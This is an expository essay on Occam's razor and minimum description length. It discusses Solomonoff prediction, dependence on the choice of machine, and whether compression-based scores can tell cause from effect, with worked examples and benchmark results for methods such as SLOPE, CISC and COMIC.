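In 2016 Sterkenburg suggested that computability plausibly limits the methods we can design, even if it does not limit the world. Solomonoff's predictor might then be as good as any method available to us. In a later chapter he rejects this too, using an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, a simple program can generate a sequence by computing, at each step, which bit the predictor gives a lower probability and making that the next bit. The predictor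 then never gives the correct bit more than an even chance. Every predictor we can run therefore fails on some computable data, and its success depends on whether its biases suit the data it is given.

### The choice of language

The exponential curve needs infinitely many terms when written as a polynomial, but only a few symbols in a language that includes exp. The invariance theorem limits the difference in description length between any two general-purpose languages to a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large.

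Given a universal machine U and a string x of a million random bits, we can build a machine V that prints x if its program starts with 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the program on U. V is also universal, because it can run any program for U with one extra bit added at the start. The shortest description of x takes about a million bits on U and one bit on V. After seeing the first 20 bits of x, a learner that uses V will be almost certain of the other 999,980.

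If the data then depart from x, the learner recovers quickly, and using V will have lengthened its description by at most about one bit. Another universal machine, W, can mislead a learner for much longer. W can repeat a block of digits or list digits one by one, but it runs U's programs only after a password of a million random bits. Given 100,000 binary digits of π, a learner that uses W will list them one by one, because that takes about 100,000 bits, while the password and the short program for π together take more than a million. The password is too long to be worth entering for any data set much shorter than a million bits.

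Sterkenburg explains why the invariance theorem does not help here. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per symbol shrinks to zero as the data grow. But scientists only ever have finite data, and for any finite data set one can find two machines that give it complexities differing by any chosen amount.

The usual reply is that nobody would choose V or W, and that natural machines differ little. This is partly right, but even a small difference between machines can change which hypothesis has the shorter description. Suppose two small programming languages can each interpret the other with a 1,000-bit program. For a gigabyte of data, 1,000 bits is a negligible part of the total, but the choice between two hypotheses depends on the difference between their totals. Changing the language can add up to 1,000 bits to one total and take up to 1,000 from the other, so the same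 hypothesis is certain to have the shorter description in both languages only when the difference is more than 2,000 bits. Two hypotheses about which of two variables causes the other may differ by far less.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine either. Solomonoff looked for one for years, then came to regard the choice of machine as a way of building in prior information. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines as those that other machines can easily simulate. He imagined universal machines simulating one another at random and asked how often each would come up in the long run, but proved that no stable frequencies exist. Sterkenburg quotes his conclusion: "There is no way to get completely rid of machine-dependence".

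Ordinary programming languages may still be a sensible choice. They have short commands for counting, sorting and arithmetic because programmers have often needed these operations, so the languages already contain some knowledge of the world. If short programs in such a language tend to be true, that knowledge is part of the reason, and short programs in a language designed for another purpose might be true less often.

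Another reply is that the choice of machine doesn't matter in the long run, because ideal learners with different machines converge on the same predictions if a computable process generates the data. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that this applies only to ideal learners, which no computer can run. Computable approximations don't always converge with one another, so a method that people and machines can use lacks the guarantee of convergence.

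### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly, in *Ockham's Razor, Truth, and Information* (2008), argues for preferring simple theories without assuming that they are more probable. He regards Bayesian justifications as circular because their priors already favour simple possibilities. He claims instead that someone who always prefers the simplest theory will change their mind as few times as possible on the way to the truth.

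Suppose a machine releases marbles at unpredictable times, and we have to say how many it will release in total. The number is finite, but we never find out whether the last marble has come out. Someone who follows Ockham's razor always gives the number seen so far. If the true number is n, they change their answer at most n times.

Now suppose someone else answers "one" before any marble has appeared. If none appears, they must eventually switch to "zero", or they would never be right if the true number were zero. A marble may come out just after they switch, forcing them back to "one". They have then changed their answer twice, while the follower of Ockham's razor has changed it once. For every true number, starting with the more complex answer adds one change in the worst case.

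Kelly's argument isn't circular, but it compares worst cases. If a marble appears early, for example, the person who guessed "one" never has to change their answer. According to Sterkenburg, a justification of Occam's razor is a reason to think that preferring simplicity helps with aims such as minimising error. Kelly's argument serves a different aim, since someone who follows the razor may be wrong for a very long time without any way of knowing it.

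Kelly also measures simplicity by how few effects a theory posits, rather than by the length of its description. In the marble problem, 618,273 is simpler than 1,000,000 because fewer marbles have to appear, even though 1,000,000 has the shorter description in most languages. His argument therefore supports MDL only where the shorter description also posits fewer effects, as when each extra term in a polynomial stands for a bend not yet seen in the data.

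### Paying for exceptions

Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative*, argue that compression itself selects causal models over superficial ones. Their example is the rule that swans are white. It shortens a list of sightings at first, but black swans, grey cygnets and albinos keep turning up, and each needs extra bits. The length of such a model is

L(superficial) = L(rule) + Σ L(exception) + L(context conditions),

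and the sum grows with the number of observations. A model of the process that colours the feathers has the length

L(causal) = L(causal structure) + L(parameters),

which stays the same as the data grow. In the long run, they conclude, only causal models compress efficiently.

We can test this with invented numbers. Suppose we want to encode the colours of 10,000 swans, and we have a record of where each swan was seen and where its ancestors lived. In the first model, swans are white, which takes 20 bits to state. In the second, they are black in Australia and white elsewhere, which takes 40 bits. In the third, which takes 100 bits, a swan inherits its colour from its ancestors, so it is black if they were Australian and white otherwise, wherever it lives now. To keep the sums simple, we assume the third model always predicts the colour correctly.

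If 1% of the swans are black, marking the exceptions to "swans are white" takes 0.081 bits per swan. If one swan in 1,000 has been moved to a place where its colour is unusual, marking the exceptions to the rule that predicts colour from place takes 0.0114 bits per swan.

| Model | Europe only, no swans moved | Worldwide, no swans moved | Worldwide, one in 1,000 moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swans are white | 20 bits | 828 | 828 |
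| White except in Australia | 40 | 40 | 154 |
| Colour is inherited | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The inheritance model has the shortest total only in the last column, and even there it needs about 5,300 swans to overtake the rule about places. In the other two columns, more data of the same kind would never help it. The argument works only if the cause and whatever usually accompanies it occur separately often enough in the data for the longer model to shorten the total description. Moving a swan separates the two, because it changes the bird's location but not its ancestry. Similarly, a weather record in which nobody touches the barometer contains no exceptions that would count against the barometer as a cause of storms.

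Minimum description length also favours including a detail of the mechanism only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it takes to state. Dittrich and Kinne describe a causal model that includes melanin, genes and evolutionary pressures. If that model took 500 bits to state, the 100-bit inheritance model would give a shorter total description at every sample size, since both predict the same colours. The longer model would be preferred only if it saved more than the extra 400 bits in describing other data, such as DNA sequences.

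Dittrich and Kinne's formula for the causal model leaves out the bits needed to describe noise. If some swans are albinos by random mutation, even the true model needs extra bits for each of them, so its total also grows in proportion to the data. The comparison then depends on which total grows more slowly. Noise also undermines a test they propose, in which the number of exceptions grows roughly in proportion to the data for a superficial model and levels off for a causal one. They count an observation as an exception if it misses the prediction by more than one standard deviation. With normally distributed noise, about 32% of observations count as exceptions even under the true model, so their number keeps growing with the data.

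The formal part of the argument is also incomplete. Dittrich and Kinne omit the proofs and leave open how fast exceptions accumulate for different kinds of pattern. In one of their lemmas, the number of exceptions shrinks exponentially during learning for good and bad models alike. This does not fit the claim that superficial models accumulate exceptions.

For AI systems, proponents rely on the training data to supply the necessary variety. They argue that people with badly distorted models of the world tend not to survive, so human writing already reflects the world's causal structure, and a system that compresses the writing will recover it. They concede that such a system may fail on unfamiliar inputs. But survival removes only the errors that harm the people who make them. Europeans believed for centuries that all swans were white, and the mistake did them no harm because the black ones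 were in Australia.

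## Can description length tell a cause from its effect?

Description length alone cannot distinguish a cause from its effect when there are only two variables. Researchers can use an ordinary MDL score to discover that air pressure accounts for the connection between barometer readings and storms, but the score is the same for several graphs whose arrows point in different directions. They break some of these ties by assuming that the separate mechanisms in a causal process are independent of one another.

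### What an MDL score finds

To use a causal graph as a code, the sender adds a table for each variable, giving its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it, and a graph with these tables is called a Bayesian network. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning Bayesian Networks* (Friedman and Yakhini, 2013) describes the resulting two-part code. The sender states the graph and the tables, then encodes each record one variable at a time, parents first, so the receiver already has the parents' values when decoding a variable. Stating each probability takes about ½ log₂ n bits for n records, as it does for the bias of a coin.

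Suppose air pressure is low on half of all days. The barometer shows the pressure correctly on 90% of days, and a storm comes on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of the others. With 1,000 days of records, each probability takes about 5 bits to encode. The totals below omit the few bits needed to name the graph and assume that the sample frequencies match these probabilities exactly.

| Graph | Probabilities to state | Bits for them | Bits for the data | Total |
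|---|---|---|---|---|
| barometer ← pressure → storm (true) | 5 | 25 | 2,191 | 2,216 |
| barometer → pressure → storm | 5 | 25 | 2,191 | 2,216 |
| storm → pressure → barometer | 5 | 25 | 2,191 | 2,216 |
| True graph plus barometer → storm | 7 | 35 | 2,191 | 2,226 |
| barometer → pressure ← storm | 6 | 30 | 2,364 | 2,394 |
| True graph without pressure → storm | 4 | 20 | 2,469 | 2,489 |

Leaving out the arrow from pressure to storms saves 5 bits on the tables but adds 278 bits to the encoded data. *On the Number of Samples Needed to Learn the Correct Structure* (Zuk, Margel and Domany, 2012) gives the general formula for a missing arrow, which lengthens the data by the number of records times the conditional mutual information. That quantity is the number of bits per record that knowing one variable provides about the other when the remaining parents are already known. The needless arrow from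 the barometer to storms adds only 10 bits to the total, because it puts two more probabilities in the tables and doesn't improve the predictions. With a million days of records, the missing arrow would add about 278,000 bits and the needless one 20.

With enough data, the score therefore rejects both kinds of error, a property that *Finding Optimal Bayesian Networks* (2013) calls local consistency. Weak arrows take longer to find. An arrow that shortens the description of the data by 0.001 bits per day and adds one probability to the tables reduces the total length only after about 6,300 days.

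The first three graphs have equal totals at every sample size. They are Markov equivalent because they imply the same independence. Once we know the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help us predict storms. But the graphs imply different results for interventions. If the second graph were right, pushing the barometer's needle down would cause storms.

*A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (Chickering, 2013) quotes a simple test by Verma and Pearl. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable that receives arrows from two variables with no arrow between them. The fifth graph in the table has a collider at pressure, which wrongly implies that barometer readings and storms are unrelated.

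Chickering proves that one can turn any graph into any equivalent graph by reversing arrows one at a time, each time choosing an arrow whose two ends have the same other parents. Such a reversal never changes the number of probabilities in the graph's tables. If X has r possible values, Y has s, and neither has other parents, then X → Y needs r − 1 probabilities for X and r(s − 1) for Y, a total of rs − 1. Y → X needs (s − 1) + s(r − 1), which is also rs − 1. Equivalent graphs can also represent exactly the same distributions, so they fit any data equally well. They therefore get the same score under AIC, BIC and the two MDL scores that Chickering examines.

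Colliders do reveal some directions. Suppose the record also includes the position of the barometer's adjusting screw, which its owner turns at random. The screw's position is unrelated to the air pressure, but once we know the reading, knowing either one helps us infer the other. Only one graph of these three variables implies this pattern, the one with arrows from both pressure and screw to the reading. MDL would recover both arrows, provided the record includes every common cause and no two influences cancel out. Two variables cannot form a collider, so X → Y and Y → X have the same total description length.

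*Estimating Causal Direction and Confounding of Two Discrete Variables* (2016) objects that giving equivalent graphs equal scores is a modelling choice. The theorems used to justify equal scores show that either graph can represent any given distribution, but not that both are equally likely to produce it. The objection is correct, and a code could reserve its short codewords for the distributions that one causal direction would typically produce. But whoever designs the code would have to know what is typical of causes and effects before seeing the data.

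### Why better compression does not help

One might blame the tie on the crudeness of the code, since a table of probabilities is far from the best imaginable compressor. But the tie remains with the shortest possible programs. Let x be the full record of barometer readings, y the full record of storms and x* the shortest program that prints x. K(y|x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it receives x* as free input. The theorem known as symmetry of information states that, up to a constant,

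K(x) + K(y|x*) = K(y) + K(x|y*).

Both sides equal K(x, y), the length of the shortest program that prints the two records together. The formula uses x* because x* contains slightly more information than x, namely the value of K(x). If the formula used x instead, the two sides could differ by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the records' length.

Rearranging the terms gives K(y) − K(y|x*) = K(x) − K(x|y*). Knowing the barometer record saves as many bits in describing the storms as knowing the storm record saves in describing the barometer. In the example above, the saving is about 173 bits per 1,000 days either way. For this reason, Marx and Vreeken (2021) warn in *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* that simply adding the data to a comparison of causal directions removes the difference between the two directions.

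Shared information is still evidence of some causal connection. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, assume that a short program computes each object in a causal graph from its parents and some independent noise. They prove that the objects' descriptions x₁, …, xₙ then satisfy

K(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ K(xⱼ | paⱼ*)

up to a constant, where paⱼ stands for the parents of xⱼ. This is the algorithmic Markov condition. It means that one can describe everything most briefly by describing how each object arises from its direct causes. If two objects share much information, then one influenced the other or something else influenced both.

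However, a long shared pattern is not enough to infer a causal link. In one of Janzing and Schölkopf's examples, two people each write down the same 1,000 binary digits, beginning 11001001. These are the digits of π, which a short program can print, so the two strings share very little information, and both people could easily have had the same idea without communicating. Even when strings share a lot of information, the condition cannot show which came first. As Marx and Vreeken point out, symmetry of information means that the condition identifies a graph only up to Markov equivalence.

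### Independent mechanisms

To get further, Janzing and Schölkopf compare descriptions of probability distributions instead of descriptions of data. Suppose X causes Y. We can imagine a source that produces values of X with probabilities P_X, and a machine that turns each value into a value of Y with probabilities P_Y|X. If nobody built the source and the machine to suit each other, a description of one should not help to describe the other. Their postulate, which Jan Lemeire and Erik Dirkx had formulated earlier, is that the mechanisms of a true causal graph share no algorithmic information. The shortest description of the whole distribution then consists of separate shortest descriptions of the mechanisms:

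K(P(X₁, …, Xₙ)) = Σ K(P(Xⱼ | parents of Xⱼ)),

again up to a constant. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) draws out a consequence for the data: given a variable's parents and its own mechanism, no other mechanism in the graph helps to compress its value.

Marx and Vreeken illustrate the idea with the altitudes and temperatures of cities. Lifting a city into the air would make it colder, but turning on the heating in every house would not change its altitude. The way temperature depends on altitude stays the same wherever people build, while the reverse conditional, the probability of each altitude given a temperature, does not. A cool city is more likely to be low-lying if most cities are on the coast than if most are in the mountains.

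A rule for choosing the direction follows in two steps. If X causes Y, the postulate gives

K(P_X) + K(P_Y|X) = K(P_XY),

where P_XY is the joint distribution of the two variables. One can also compute the joint distribution by multiplying P_Y by P_X|Y. Separate descriptions of those two factors therefore form one possible description of P_XY, and cannot be shorter than the shortest one. Hence, up to a constant,

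K(P_X) + K(P_Y|X) ≤ K(P_Y) + K(P_X|Y).

This second step is a fact about compression that holds for any two variables, so only the postulate distinguishes cause from effect. The difference the rule relies on is also limited, because the longer sum can be at most about twice the shorter one. Each of the two factors in the longer sum can be computed from the joint distribution, so neither takes more bits to describe than the joint distribution does.

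### A cause that shifts its effect

Janzing and Schölkopf apply the rule to a cause with two values that shifts a normally distributed effect. For example, a heater is on for half of all days, chosen at random. The room's temperature is normally distributed around 20 degrees when the heater is on and around 16 when it is off, with a standard deviation σ of 1 degree in both cases. The midpoint μ is then 18 degrees, and the shift λ is 2 degrees in either direction.

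In the causal direction, the heater's distribution is that of a fair coin, which has no numbers to state. The temperature, given the heater's state, requires μ, λ and σ. In the reverse direction, one begins with the distribution of temperatures, which has two humps. Describing it already takes μ, λ and σ. One then has to give the probability that the heater is on at each temperature y, which is

P(on | y) = ½ [1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)].

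This is an S-shaped curve. The probability is 50% at 18 degrees and 98% at 19. The curve depends on two numbers, its midpoint μ and its steepness λ/σ². If each number takes 10 bits, the totals are as follows.

| Direction | Numbers for the supposed cause | Numbers for the supposed effect | Bits, described separately | Bits, if the second description may use the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater → temperature | none | μ, λ, σ | 30 | 30 |
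| Temperature → heater | μ, λ, σ | μ, λ/σ² | 50 | 30 |

The 20 extra bits are the information that the two reverse factors share. If temperature controlled the heater, it would be a strange coincidence that the curve's midpoint lay exactly between the humps and that its steepness matched the humps' width and the distance between them. Moving the midpoint to 16 degrees, for instance, would turn the heater on for half of the days in the lower hump. Temperatures on days with the heater on would then form a tall hump at 20 and a lopsided one just above 16, instead of a single normal distribution.

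The last column of the table shows that the rule depends on keeping the descriptions separate. A receiver who knows μ, λ and σ can calculate the S-shaped curve, so an efficient sender would not transmit the curve's two numbers. With that saving, both directions take 30 bits, which is symmetry of information again, applied to distributions. The rule therefore finds the cause only by comparing descriptions that are longer than necessary.

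The difference is also small. A sample of 1,000 days justifies stating each number to about 5 bits, so the reverse direction takes only 10 extra bits, and a million days would raise this to 20. Both differences are far smaller than the constants disregarded in Kolmogorov complexity, such as the length of an interpreter between two programming languages. Janzing and Schölkopf also count the fact that one distribution has two humps and the other an S-shape as part of the constant. They admit some unease about the complexity of a "true" distribution, since a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number would have infinite complexity.

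They therefore construct cases in which the difference can grow without limit. Let X be a string of n bits. The chance of a 1 at each position has one of two values, set by the matching bit of a random n-bit string c. A machine produces Y from X by adding noise in the same way at every position. Describing the distribution of X takes about n bits, because the description must include c, while the description of the machine has a fixed length. In the reverse direction, describing the distribution of Y also takes about n bits, because it includes c too. The distribution of X given Y depends on the bias at each position as well, so its description must include c a second time. The totals are about n bits in the causal direction and 2n bits in the reverse direction. For a string of a million bits, no ordinary choice of programming language could change which description is shorter.

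### From distributions to data

Nobody knows the true distributions, so a method has to work with samples. Janzing and Schölkopf considered fitting a model in each direction and comparing the total lengths of model and data, but they doubted that this followed from their theory. Even if the source and the machine are independent, estimates of them from the same finite sample may not be, because both depend on which values of X happen to occur.

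Marx and Vreeken proved a theorem that connects the postulate to two-part codes. They consider a message that states four things in turn, each as briefly as possible: the distribution P_X, the recorded values of X with the help of P_X, the mechanism P_Y|X, and the recorded values of Y with the help of that mechanism and the values of X. Averaged over the data that P_XY generates, the length of this message equals

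K(P_X) + K(P_Y|X) + H(P_XY)

up to a constant, where H(P_XY) is the entropy of the joint distribution. The reverse direction gives K(P_Y) + K(P_X|Y) plus the same entropy. The data thus add the same average cost to both directions, and comparing the totals leads to the same choice as comparing the descriptions of the distributions.

The theorem applies to variables with finitely many values and rational probabilities, and all four distributions must have finite complexity. It also takes the true distributions as the models, so it doesn't cover errors in estimating them. Marx and Vreeken assume that no hidden variable influences both X and Y, and that there are no causal cycles. Above all, they assume the postulate. The theorem shows that two-part codes for data can preserve the postulate's preference, but it gives no independent reason to believe the postulate.

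They warn that the code for the second model must ignore the data on the first variable, even though using those data would shorten the message. Suppose the sender encodes the reverse model, P_X|Y, with the help of the data on Y that the receiver already has. A long record of room temperatures shows both humps, from which the receiver can work out most of the S-shaped curve. The reverse model then takes fewer bits to encode, and the difference between the directions may vanish.

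### Relationships without a direction

For some pairs of variables, the postulate holds equally well in both directions. Suppose X is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and Y equals 0.6X plus independent normal noise with variance 0.64. Y then also has mean 0 and variance 1, and because the joint distribution is symmetric in X and Y, X equals 0.6Y plus independent normal noise with variance 0.64.

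Other linear relationships with normal noise have different numbers in the two directions, but no useful asymmetry either. Janzing and Steudel (2009), in *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory*, show that someone who knows P_X|Y must still state the mean and standard deviation of Y. Describing Y without P_X|Y takes only the same two numbers, so knowing P_X|Y does not shorten the description.

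Cause and effect can usually be told apart when the distributions are not normal. Let X be a random digit from 0 to 9, and let Y be X plus a coin toss counted as 0 or 1. The noise in Y is the same for every value of X, but the noise in the reverse direction depends on Y. If Y is 5, X may be 4 or 5, but if Y is 0, X must be 0. Janzing and Steudel study smooth distributions in which Y is a function of X plus independent noise. They prove that P_X|Y then determines P_Y except for a few numbers. If Y were the cause, P_Y would therefore have to match the mechanism P_X|Y almost perfectly, which would be a remarkable coincidence if P_Y is complex but not if two numbers are enough to describe it.

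The code must also be able to express the asymmetry between cause and effect. *Identifying Causal Direction via Dense Functional Classes* (2025) reports a result by Schultheiss and Bühlmann that, in linear models, a score that treats the noise as normal can identify the graph only up to Markov equivalence, even when the true noise is not normal. A class of models can also be so flexible that it describes both directions equally well. According to *Structural Agnostic Modeling* (2018), if the two directions have models with the same structure and number of parameters, their MDL scores become equal in large samples. *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) explains that going beyond Markov equivalence requires both a restricted class of models that contains the true one and the expectation that the causal direction is usually simpler.

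The rule also fails for many time series, even though their causal direction is known to be that of time. Suppose the same mechanism produces each day's weather from the previous day's, and the weather's long-run statistics are constant. The mechanisms for Tuesday and Wednesday are identical, so they share all their information and violate the postulate. Janzing and Schölkopf show that comparing the complexities of the forward and backward mechanisms does not help either. If only one set of long-run statistics is possible under the forward mechanism, that mechanism determines the statistics, and the mechanism and statistics together determine the backward mechanism. The backward mechanism's description is therefore at most a constant number of bits longer than the forward one's.

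### Hidden common causes

The barometer and storms remain correlated even if nobody records the air pressure, though neither causes the other. A method that compares only the two possible arrows will pick a wrong arrow or make no choice. A better response, which the postulate allows, is to reject every graph of the recorded variables. Janzing and Schölkopf do this when each graph leaves information shared between its mechanisms, and they then suspect a hidden common cause, a bias in how the sample was selected or a causal loop.

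In one example, a hidden string of n random bits determines the distributions of both X and Y. Separate descriptions of the two distributions take 2n bits in total, because each contains the hidden string. A graph that includes the string as a common cause needs only n bits.

Kaltenpoth and Vreeken's *Causal Discovery with Hidden Confounders using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* gives a more ordinary case, in which one hidden variable affects four measured ones with strengths of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The covariance of two measured variables (how they vary together) is the product of their strengths. The six pairs have covariances of 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56. A graph without the hidden variable needs an arrow between every pair and has to reproduce all six covariances, although the four strengths determine them.

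Kaltenpoth and Vreeken conclude that a hidden variable can give the shortest description only if the true process contains one. But the shortest description may leave out a hidden variable that the true process does contain, so a hidden common cause may go unnoticed. For linear models with normal noise, they prove that the right number of hidden variables can be found, but only under strict conditions. For example, each hidden variable must affect at least four measured ones, and few other arrows may lead into that group. The result therefore does not apply to barometer readings and storms, which are only two variables.

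### How far to trust the postulate

The postulate is plausible when different processes produced the cause and the mechanism, as with the altitudes of cities and the physics of the atmosphere. It is less plausible when one has adapted to the other. A doctor who knows how patients respond to a drug will choose doses to suit that response, so the distribution of doses contains information about the mechanism. Janzing and Schölkopf would say that the graph is incomplete because it omits a causal link from the drug's known effects to the doctor's choices. The case would then not be a counterexample to the postulate, but someone who has only a table of doses and outcomes cannot tell whether such a link exists.

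Janzing and Schölkopf treat the independence of mechanisms as a first principle. They note that deriving it from their causal principle would be circular, because their derivation of that principle already assumes independent mechanisms. Practical methods replace Kolmogorov complexity with computable code lengths, and their success on real cause-effect pairs tests the postulate as much as it tests compression. Minimising total description length alone does not favour describing each mechanism separately. A learner can describe the heater and the room in 30 bits in either direction, but only one of those descriptions correctly predicts what happens when someone opens a window.

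## How well do compression-based methods find causes in real data?

On a standard collection of real cause-effect pairs, methods that compare code lengths pick the right cause in 67% to 87% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The results depend heavily on the details of the encoding, and a method that does well on the real pairs can be wrong most of the time on artificial ones. Data from several environments can greatly increase the difference in code length between the two causal directions, but the structure that compresses such data best may not be the causal one.

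Researchers usually test these methods on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, 108 data sets from fields such as meteorology, biology and economics. Each has two variables whose causal direction is already clear, such as altitude and temperature. Most methods require each variable to be a single number per observation, which leaves 95 to 99 pairs depending on the version. Accuracy figures usually give closely related pairs less weight so that no one subject dominates.

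### A regression score for pairs

Marx and Vreeken (2017), in *Telling Cause from Effect using MDL-based Local and Global Regression*, present a program called SLOPE that takes two columns of n numbers and assumes that they have no hidden common cause. It first scales both variables to the same range. To test whether X causes Y, it encodes X without any model, at −log₂ τ_X bits per value, where τ_X is the smallest gap between two recorded values. It then fits five kinds of curve that predict Y from X (linear, quadratic, cubic, exponential and reciprocal) and keeps the one with the shortest total description. That total includes the type of curve, its coefficients and the prediction errors, which SLOPE encodes as normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_Y|X. Altogether,

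L(X → Y) = −n log₂ τ_X + L(curve) + n log₂(σ_Y|X √(2πe) / τ_Y).

SLOPE repeats this with the variables swapped and chooses the direction with the shorter total. The terms for τ_X and τ_Y appear in both totals, so they cancel:

L(Y → X) − L(X → Y) = n log₂(σ_X|Y / σ_Y|X) + L(reverse curve) − L(curve).

If the typical error on 1,000 points is 0.10 in one direction and 0.11 in the other, the first term is 138 bits. A coefficient takes somewhat over 20 bits to state, so adding one is worthwhile if it reduces the typical error by about 2%. The errors usually matter much more than the complexity of the curves.

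When both curves are straight lines, each leaves the same fraction of its target's variance unexplained, so SLOPE in effect chooses as the cause whichever variable has the larger standard deviation relative to its range. This choice is often right when the cause is spread evenly over its range and the effect, which includes added noise, is more bell-shaped. It tends to be wrong when the cause is normally distributed and the noise is uniform. Straight lines made up 54.6% of the functions that SLOPE fitted to the Tübingen pairs.

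SLOPE can also add local curves when a value of X occurs more than once. For example, if X is age in whole years and 100 people in the data are 40 years old, SLOPE sorts their 100 values of Y, spaces them evenly along an interval and fits a curve to them. It keeps local curves only if they shorten the total description. They describe how Y varies among people of the same age, which a single curve through all the data cannot do.

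But sorting discards the original order of the 100 values. Restoring it would take about 525 bits, which SLOPE doesn't count. If only one variable has repeated values, the score omits these bits in only one direction. It therefore tends to favour the more coarsely recorded variable as the cause, regardless of the true causal direction.

On 98 Tübingen pairs, SLOPE reached a weighted accuracy of 82.4%, while four rival methods scored between 56% and 71%. It was right on all 32 pairs where its confidence scores were highest. Without local curves, its accuracy fell to 72.1%, so some of its advantage may come from how finely the variables were recorded. Marx and Vreeken also generated 100 artificial data sets of 1,000 points for each of many combinations of cause, function and noise. For most combinations, SLOPE and a rival, IGCI, were right on nearly all the data sets.

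SLOPE's significance test measures whether one code is reliably shorter than the other, not whether the shorter code gives the causal direction. The test relies on the fact that a rival code has at most a 2^−k chance of beating the true one by k bits. Marx and Vreeken use a code length halfway between the two directions as the null hypothesis, although no actual distribution corresponds to it. A difference of 20 bits between the directions then gives a p-value of about 0.001, and with 1,000 points, a 1.4% difference in the size of the errors is enough to produce it. SLOPE's decisions were significant at this level for 83 of the 98 pairs, but about 15% of those decisions, by weight, were wrong.

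### Other codes for pairs

Budhathoki and Vreeken (2017), in *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity*, use normalised maximum likelihood for variables with a limited number of values. Their method, CISC, encodes X with one table of probabilities, and Y with a separate table for each value of X. For a column of n records, a table's code length is

S(X) = n H(X) + log₂ R,

where H(X) is the entropy of the observed frequencies and log₂ R is the penalty for the table's flexibility.

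The entropy terms for X and for Y given X add up to the entropy of the pairs, and so do the terms for Y and for X given Y. This total is the same in both directions, so only the penalties can distinguish them. If every table for Y allows for all of Y's values, its penalty depends only on the number of those values and the number of records the table covers. The decision then depends on how often each value of X and each value of Y occurs, but not on how the two variables are related.

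For example, suppose we have 1,000 records in which X has two equally common values and Y has ten. The penalties come to 70.8 bits if X comes first and 74.3 if Y does, so CISC would pick X as the cause even if the variables were unrelated. Such a rule can still beat chance if causes and effects tend to have differently shaped distributions.

CISC identified the correct causal direction in about 67% of 95 Tübingen pairs, including all 21 on which it was most confident. Two rival methods for discrete data did no better than chance. For each of seven families of distributions, Budhathoki and Vreeken also generated 1,000 artificial pairs with 1,000 points each. CISC matched or beat both rivals in all but one family.

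Neural networks can fit more varied relationships than SLOPE's five curves, but using one requires a way to count the bits needed to describe it. Tran, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Causal Direction via Variational Bayesian Compression*, give each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. Their code length is the average number of bits needed to encode the data under these distributions, plus the divergence of the distributions from a prior that sender and receiver agree on beforehand. A weight that the data barely constrain can stay close to its prior and add almost no bits.

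Bits-back coding justifies this sum. The sender uses part of another message to choose the weights at random from their distributions. The receiver can later work out those distributions and recover that part of the message from the chosen weights. The bits used to choose the weights therefore don't count toward the model's description length, so that length is only the divergence.

The COMIC method uses a network with one hidden layer of 20 units to predict the mean and standard deviation of the effect. It rescales both variables to mean 0 and variance 1, and encodes the supposed cause with a standard normal distribution. Both variables then get the same code length, so the decision depends entirely on the two networks, one for each possible causal direction. COMIC was right on 87% of 99 Tübingen pairs. On 12 artificial benchmarks, with 1,000 or 1,500 points per pair, its accuracy ranged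 from 89% to 100%.

Tran and colleagues also trained the same networks without the complexity penalty. Accuracy stayed about the same on the five easiest benchmarks but fell substantially on the others, including the Tübingen pairs. This is good evidence that the model's length matters as well as its fit.

However, the accuracy also depends on the details of the code. With other codes for the cause, the Tübingen accuracy ranged from 80% to 91%, although the 91% came with less reliable confidence scores. Widening the hidden layer to 100 units reduced the accuracy to 78%, and 500 units reduced it to 64%. With 99 pairs, the margin of error around 87% is about seven percentage points, so the benchmark is too small to show which of several similar codes is best. The correct answers are also public, which makes it easy to favour choices that happen to suit these pairs.

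### What the postulate does not guarantee

The postulate that a cause and its mechanism share no information concerns the shortest descriptions of the true distributions, but practical scores use finite data and chosen codes. In *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024) argue that the postulate therefore does not guarantee that such a score will return the correct direction. The inequality between the description lengths in the two directions requires the true distributions, holds only up to an unknown constant and uses Kolmogorov complexity, which cannot be computed. Replacing Kolmogorov complexity with an MDL code makes the description lengths computable, but the inequality then holds only on average, and the result depends on the code.

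Dhir and colleagues propose stating the assumptions explicitly as a prior. They build one model in which X causes Y and another in which Y causes X. In each, they draw the cause's distribution and the mechanism independently from a prior. They then calculate the data's probability under each model, averaged over its prior, and choose the model with the higher one. This amounts to comparing two Bayesian mixture codes, and they accept that their method can be seen as a form of MDL.

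The method can work even if both models are flexible enough to fit any data. In the heater example, a prior for the causal direction might choose the two average temperatures and their spread at random. If we rewrite any such choice in the reverse direction, the distribution of temperatures always matches the S-shaped curve. A reverse prior that draws the distribution and the curve independently would rarely produce such a match, so it gives such data a lower probability. If independence in one direction always implied independence in the other, the two models could be indistinguishable.

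If one of the two models is correct and both were equally likely beforehand, the probability of choosing the wrong one is

P(error) = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV is the total variation distance between the data sets that the two models generate. It is 0 if the models generate every data set with the same probability, and 1 if they never generate the same data set. Dhir and colleagues estimated the error for their own models, which are based on Gaussian processes (a flexible way to put a prior on curves), using 100 generated data sets of 1,000 points. They found an error rate of approximately zero.

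That figure assumes that the prior describes the world correctly. Dhir and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, the true error rate differs from the calculated one by at most the average distance between the real data distributions and the modelled ones. But these distances are between distributions of whole data sets, so they can be large even if the model is only slightly wrong about each point. For 1,000 tosses, the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time is about 0.89, which is so large that the theorem hardly limits the error rate.

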